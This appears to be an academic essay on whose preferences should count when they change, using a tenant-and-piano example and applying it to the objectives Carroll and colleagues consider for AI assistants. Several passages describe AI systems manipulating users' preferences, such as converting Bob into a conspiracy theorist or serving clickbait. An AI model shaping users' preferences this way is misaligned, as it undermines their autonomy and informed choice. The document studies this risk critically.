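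In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious machine with as much moral worth as a human being, whose makers designed it to fly into the sun on a scientific mission and to be delighted to do it. They think its makers have wronged it by giving it too low a view of its own worth. They argue that such AI should have self-respect that matches its moral status, and should be free to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones it was made with.

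Petersen is right that a desire can have worth even if something outside the agent produced it. But unlike evolution, which gained nothing from parents' devotion, the company profits from a system with few demands, so outsiders have reason to distrust its assurance that the system is content. Asking the system would not settle whether it is content either. Tagliabue and Dung point out that if training rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, the denial is not evidence that it has none, and a trained claim to be suffering would be equally uninformative.

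The dispute matters only for systems with moral worth of their own, and no pattern of choices is enough to establish that. If the invoice system had such worth, it would probably pass a test like the one with the four rooms, going straight to the invoices and paying to stay there. Petersen could accept that as a sign of a good life, but Schwitzgebel and Garza would want to know whether the system had ever had a real chance to want anything else.

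## Which preferences should count when they change

A company can give an AI system convenient desires from the start, whereas people begin with their own desires but can lose them. Someone who then checks only whether these people are satisfied may find nothing wrong. If preferences can change, the instruction "satisfy people's preferences" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food, so whatever the assistant does will go against one of her requests.

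Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics because economists have largely ignored it, even though it causes problems for both their explanations and their advice. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried harder to say whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise the idea that society should simply satisfy the preferences people have. By that standard, a fox that no longer wants grapes loses nothing when someone keeps them from it. Elster thought such a preference deserved little weight because the lack of grapes had produced it without the fox noticing. The fox changes its belief about how the grapes taste,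 but people can also stop wanting things without changing their beliefs.

The serious cases involve people who have learned to expect little. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that preferences adapt to what is available, so a woman with no chance of an education may not report wanting one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise the same problem for AI assistants whose users have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings. We can call a new preference better informed when it comes from learning something, but not when the person has merely adapted to her circumstances.

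But some adaptation is reasonable. A runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming is better off than one who spends thirty years longing to run, and it would be odd to discount her love of swimming because of how it began. Elster himself distinguished the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Donald Bruckner later argued that many adaptive preferences are rational, and proposed using the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. The swimmer would pass that test, but so might a woman who has accepted her lack of schooling so completely that she approves of having accepted it.

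The tenant with the piano next door could be like either the fox or the swimmer. The tenant's price for quiet may have fallen to 5 pounds because they gave up hope of getting it, or because they came to like the music.

### Wants that have passed

We could instead give the earlier preference some weight. Carroll and colleagues borrowed their reluctant poet from Derek Parfit, who also asked whether ambitions we have lost still give us reasons to act. We want some things only if we will still want them when we get them. If I want ice cream for this evening but lose my appetite before then, nobody has let me down by not bringing it. But a young man who wants above all to be a poet may want this even if he later stops wanting it. Parfit asked whether that early desire gives him any reason to write poems in middle age, when he no longer cares to.

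Most people's first answer is that past preferences should not count, and some philosophers, including Richard Brandt, held that past desires never do. Pettigrew (2018) disagrees in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, and starts with a case involving two people. Roshni's grandmother, who has now died, gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and always hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going. If she goes because her grandmother wanted her to, few of us would call that a mistake.

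Pettigrew then describes Blandine, who spent her youth preparing for a life in music. She gave up time with friends to practise, and studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to be a physicist. Two offers arrive in the same week, one from a band and one from a university physics department. She got the university offer because she had studied hard. Pettigrew argues that if Roshni may give weight to her grandmother's wishes, Blandine may give weight to those of her former self. Pettigrew also makes the stronger claim that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give those selves' wishes some weight.

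The main difficulty comes from Robert Nozick, who said that you can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment for it. The older Blandine likewise never asked for the favour her younger self did her. Pettigrew replies that nearly every political system enforces some positive obligations. Even if he is right, someone still has to work out how much physics the older Blandine should give up in return for a given amount of piano practice.

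### Choices that change the chooser

Blandine's change of heart happened to her, but other people can see such a change coming and have to decide whether to bring it about. Edna Ullmann-Margalit called these choices "big decisions", such as having a child or emigrating. They change what a person cares about, so the person may judge the decision by different standards afterwards than when making it.

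L. A. Paul added that people often can't know beforehand what the new life will be like. Someone who has never been a parent may read a great deal about parenthood and still be unable to imagine how losing a job would compare with seeing their child lose one. Paul suggested that a person in this position could instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That describes how some people decide to have children, but it is less help to a landlord or a government, whose decisions change other people.

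Pettigrew, who had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, uses the book to look for a rule that someone facing such a choice could apply. One candidate is to judge each moment by the values the person holds at that moment. Pettigrew tests it on Aneri, who can become either a conservation officer or a police officer and values conformity a little more than directing her own work. Conservation would suit her fairly well. Police work would frustrate her if her values stayed the same, but she expects the job to change them. Under this rule, she should join the police if her new values would fit police work even slightly better than her present values fit conservation, however much she would change. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she cares about now. But if only her present values counted, she could never have a good reason to outgrow them.

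### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. When she decides, she uses her present beliefs, which should already reflect what she learned earlier, but she uses a weighted average of all her selves' values. She scores each option only by the values of the selves who would exist if she chose it.

Suppose Aneri gives conservation a score of 5, now and later. She gives police work 3 now but would give it 10 once she was used to it. If her present self has weight w and her future self has weight 1 − w, police work scores 3w + 10(1 − w). This is more than conservation's 5 when w is below 5/7, or about 0.71, and in that case she should join the police.

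We can do a similar sum for the piano, using the tenant's two valuations of quiet, 20 pounds and 5, and the neighbour's cost of 12. With weight q on the January self and the rest on the July self, quiet is worth

20q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 15q.

This is more than 12 when q is more than 7/15, or about 47 per cent. With equal weights, quiet is worth 12.50 pounds, 50 pence more than the alternative. Moving 4 per cent of the total weight from January to July reverses the answer.

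This sum counts both selves as if both will exist, but the decision determines which later self exists. If the playing stops in January, there will never be a tenant who values quiet at 5 pounds. Pettigrew's rule allows for this by scoring quiet only by the selves that quiet would produce. But to apply the rule, we need to know how good each month is for the tenant, and a valuation gives only the difference between a month of quiet and a month of piano. Suppose the January tenant would score a quiet month at 30 pounds and a month of piano at 10 pounds. The difference could have shrunk to 5 pounds by July in at least two ways.

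| What six months of piano did | July tenant's score for quiet | July tenant's score for piano |
|---|---|---|
| Made the piano easier to bear | 30 | 25 |
| Made quiet less of a pleasure | 15 | 10 |

If the playing stops, the tenant never changes and scores every month at 30. If it continues and the piano becomes easier to bear, the tenant's weighted score is 10q + 25(1 − q). Adding the neighbour's 12 pounds gives 37 − 15q, which exceeds 30 when q is below 7/15, as in the first sum. If quiet has become less of a pleasure instead, the tenant scores the piano at 10 throughout, and the total is 22, which is 8 pounds less than for quiet whatever the weights. The tenant would name the same prices in both cases, so someone who recorded only the prices could not tell which change had happened.

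The scores of different selves also have to be in the same units, and a pound may matter more to one self than to another. One proposal is to score everyone's worst imaginable outcome as 0 and their best as 1. Pettigrew rejects this with the example of a man who keeps imagining worse and worse tortures. Each new torture would become his 0 and raise the scores of other outcomes, so a lemon ice cream would count as more valuable to him because he had imagined something horrible.

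Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' more basic objection is that a person's life has a practical unity that a collection of moments lacks. Pettigrew points out that people who have changed a great deal do say "I was a different person then". But the tenant has only got used to a piano, and is unlikely to say that.

### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps people can decide for themselves which of their preferences should count, because they often have preferences about what to prefer. Pettigrew describes someone who enjoys reality television and spy fiction but would rather enjoy Handel and Virginia Woolf. The smoker who wishes she had no taste for cigarettes is similar. Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to letting these higher preferences decide. A tenant who wishes in January that music bothered them less could then accept the July figure, while one who is proud of having sensitive ears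 could reject it. This approach is attractive because no outsider has to judge which of the tenant's preferences is better.

But higher preferences can change along with the lower ones. If the tenant gets used to the piano, they may become glad to be tolerant, and if they keep a quiet flat, they may stay glad to be sensitive. Either way, they would endorse the preferences they ended up with. We could ask which of these higher preferences the tenant would prefer to have, but that preference could change too. Someone who wants to love Handel may also dislike herself for being a snob about television.

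Pettigrew also doubts that preferences about our own preferences deserve priority. If I enjoy spy fiction but wish I enjoyed Woolf instead, I can resolve the conflict by learning to love Woolf or by giving up the wish. Either would make my preferences consistent, so consistency is no reason to favour the first.

Other people can influence these preferences too. A neighbour who persuaded the tenant that minding music was petty would have changed both what the tenant wanted and what the tenant wanted to want. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent preferences about what to want, because its reward functions score what the system does, not the change from one reward function to another.

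Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *Old Chicago against Static Welfare Economics*, find in the work of Frank Knight and James Buchanan the more modest idea that the only trait constant over time and across people is a vaguely defined urge to have better preferences. This may be true, but the urge is too vague to settle the choice between 20 pounds and 5. It gives more reason to protect people's freedom to experiment than to satisfy any particular preference they have.

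### Five more objectives for an AI system

An AI system in training needs a definite objective. Carroll and colleagues consider five objectives besides scoring outcomes by a person's initial, current or final preferences. To compare them, suppose an assistant can pay the tenant's neighbour 12 pounds a month of the tenant's money to keep quiet for a year. If the assistant does nothing, the value the tenant puts on quiet falls to 5 pounds by July, as before, and stays there. As long as the flat is quiet, that value stays at 20 pounds.

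The natural shifts objective scores each action by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. It is meant to let people develop without the system pushing them or holding them back. In the tenant's case, the assistant buys quiet for four months, when the tenant's natural valuations would have been 20, 17.50, 15 and 12.50 pounds. It stops in the fifth month because a tenant who had been hearing the piano would by then value quiet at only 10 pounds, even though this tenant has not been hearing it and still values quiet at 20. The objective also leaves out helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. And it can still reward influence. Parfit's would-be poet would go on wanting to be a poet if left to himself, so scoring by his natural preferences favours pushing him into a life he will hate.

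Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from influencing the person's preferences, which must develop exactly as they would have without it. Within that limit, the system satisfies the preferences the person has at each moment. In January the assistant may not arrange even one month of quiet, because that would delay the tenant getting used to the piano. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examined, the only optimal behaviour under this objective was to do nothing.

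Under myopic reward, the system does whatever the person's current self likes best at each step and ignores the future, so it has no reason to change anyone for a later benefit. The assistant buys quiet in January because 20 is more than 12, and it does the same every later month for the same reason. It does not account for the possibility that half a year of piano might save the tenant the expense. This short-sightedness also makes a system worse at teaching or therapy, and it does not stop the system from serving clickbait.

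Designers could also pick one privileged reward function and use it throughout. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the result if the designers choose well. But the result depends on the choice, since the assistant buys quiet every month if they privilege the January tenant and never if they privilege the July one. A popular candidate is what the person would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when preferences change because people learn, but it gives no answer when two well-informed selves want different things. Privileging a preference also doesn't always preserve it, as the would-be poet's case shows.

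The last objective considers only ways of acting that are unambiguously desirable, meaning that every self the person could become, scoring the whole course of events, likes them at least as much as the system doing nothing. From these, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all those selves welcome. For example, a system may teach piano to a beginner who wants lessons if the trained player she would become is also glad of them.

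In other cases, the test often leaves the system with nothing it may do. The tenant who values a month of quiet at 5 pounds loses 7 pounds on each month bought for 12, so the assistant may not buy any. The same happens with Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob scores each showing of conspiracy theories 110 points worse than doing nothing, and nothing else the system does can make up for it. Bob as a believer would love the change, but the original Bob's objection is enough to rule it out.

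Adding another possible self can only add another veto. Under this test, even a self that nobody would want to create gets a veto, as long as some course of action could produce it.

The test also depends on which arrangement is the default. Suppose the building is quiet by default, and the neighbour would pay up to 12 pounds a month for permission to play. The July tenant would accept, but the January tenant would want at least 20, so the building stays quiet. Unambiguous desirability therefore favours whichever arrangement is already in place.

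Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are somewhat reassured that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Judging how the change came about

Two tenants might both value quiet at 5 pounds by July, but the first tenant's neighbour simply practised, while the second's arranged a free six-month trial to wear the tenant down before negotiating a price. Any rule based only on the tenants' preferences before and after must treat the two alike, but many of us would trust the first tenant's valuation more than the second's. Several writers therefore propose judging the process by which a preference changed.

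The simplest standard is that choices count if they are voluntary and informed, which is roughly the economist Viktor Vanberg's view. But in an experiment by Scott Halpern and colleagues, telling people how their choices had been influenced did little to change them. The researchers gave seriously ill patients end-of-life care planning forms with one option already ticked. When that option was comfort care, 77 per cent of patients chose comfort care, compared with 43 per cent when it was life-prolonging treatment. The researchers then explained what they had done and offered everyone a chance to switch, but only two of 132 patients did. The patients may have been content with either option, or may have come to prefer the one that was ticked for them.

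The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker accepts that people constantly shape one another's preferences, and would treat the resulting preferences as legitimate as long as different influences compete and none has a monopoly. By this standard, an assistant that someone consults about everything is more worrying than a newspaper with rivals. But competition does not guarantee that people think about what they are offered, and someone facing too many options may simply accept the preselected one. Sugden judges markets only by what people have the opportunity to choose. Sen also cares about the process, including whether people are free to question the norms they grew up with and revise their preferences.

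Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, arguing that developers should train a general assistant to meet an agreed standard of good assistance and treat users' preferences as information it needs for the job. A good assistant does not presume to know what someone wants, admits that some choices are hard, and lets the person's values grow through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or confining them. Training already works partly this way, they note, because the people who compare answers usually judge how helpful or harmless each one is, not which they would personally enjoy.

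When Alice asks for fast food, such an assistant might remind her of what she said before and why, and then let her decide. But Alice had asked it to refuse, and a good human assistant might well do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should respect people's autonomy, and also that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests. They leave society to negotiate the details.

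Kanwal and Tran are more specific. They propose five limits on how an AI system may change someone:

- It should not set the person's short-term wants, goals and deeper values against one another.
- The person should endorse the whole course of events when looking back at the end.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
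- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

If we ask people to look back at the end, we rely on the judgment of someone the system may have shaped. Once Bob is a believer, he would endorse his own conversion. The other limits help in his case, because a system that converts him with false theories adds to his errors. They help less with the tenant, who holds no false beliefs in July and may be quite happy with the piano.

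The remaining limit is on how far preferences may move. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and without it, and they cap both the gap and its running total. Compared with a quiet flat, the piano changes the tenant's valuation by 2.50 pounds after one month and 15 pounds after six. The running total is then 52.50 pounds, and it grows by another 15 pounds every month even though the tenant's valuation has stopped changing. Any lasting change would therefore eventually exceed a fixed cap on the total, including a love of reading inspired by a good teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor, which avoids the problem only if the human tutor would have had much the same effect. They also accept that leaving people alone is the wrong comparison for someone who is already becoming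 addicted, and that their five limits are moral choices and others are possible.

Judging how a preference was changed does not settle what to do afterwards. Even if everyone agrees that the second neighbour's free trial was a trick, the tenant still minds the piano very little by July. Silencing it would cost the neighbour 12 pounds a month and give the tenant something they now value at 5 pounds. Teaching the tenant to mind it again would be another manipulation. It would have been easier to forbid the trial in January.
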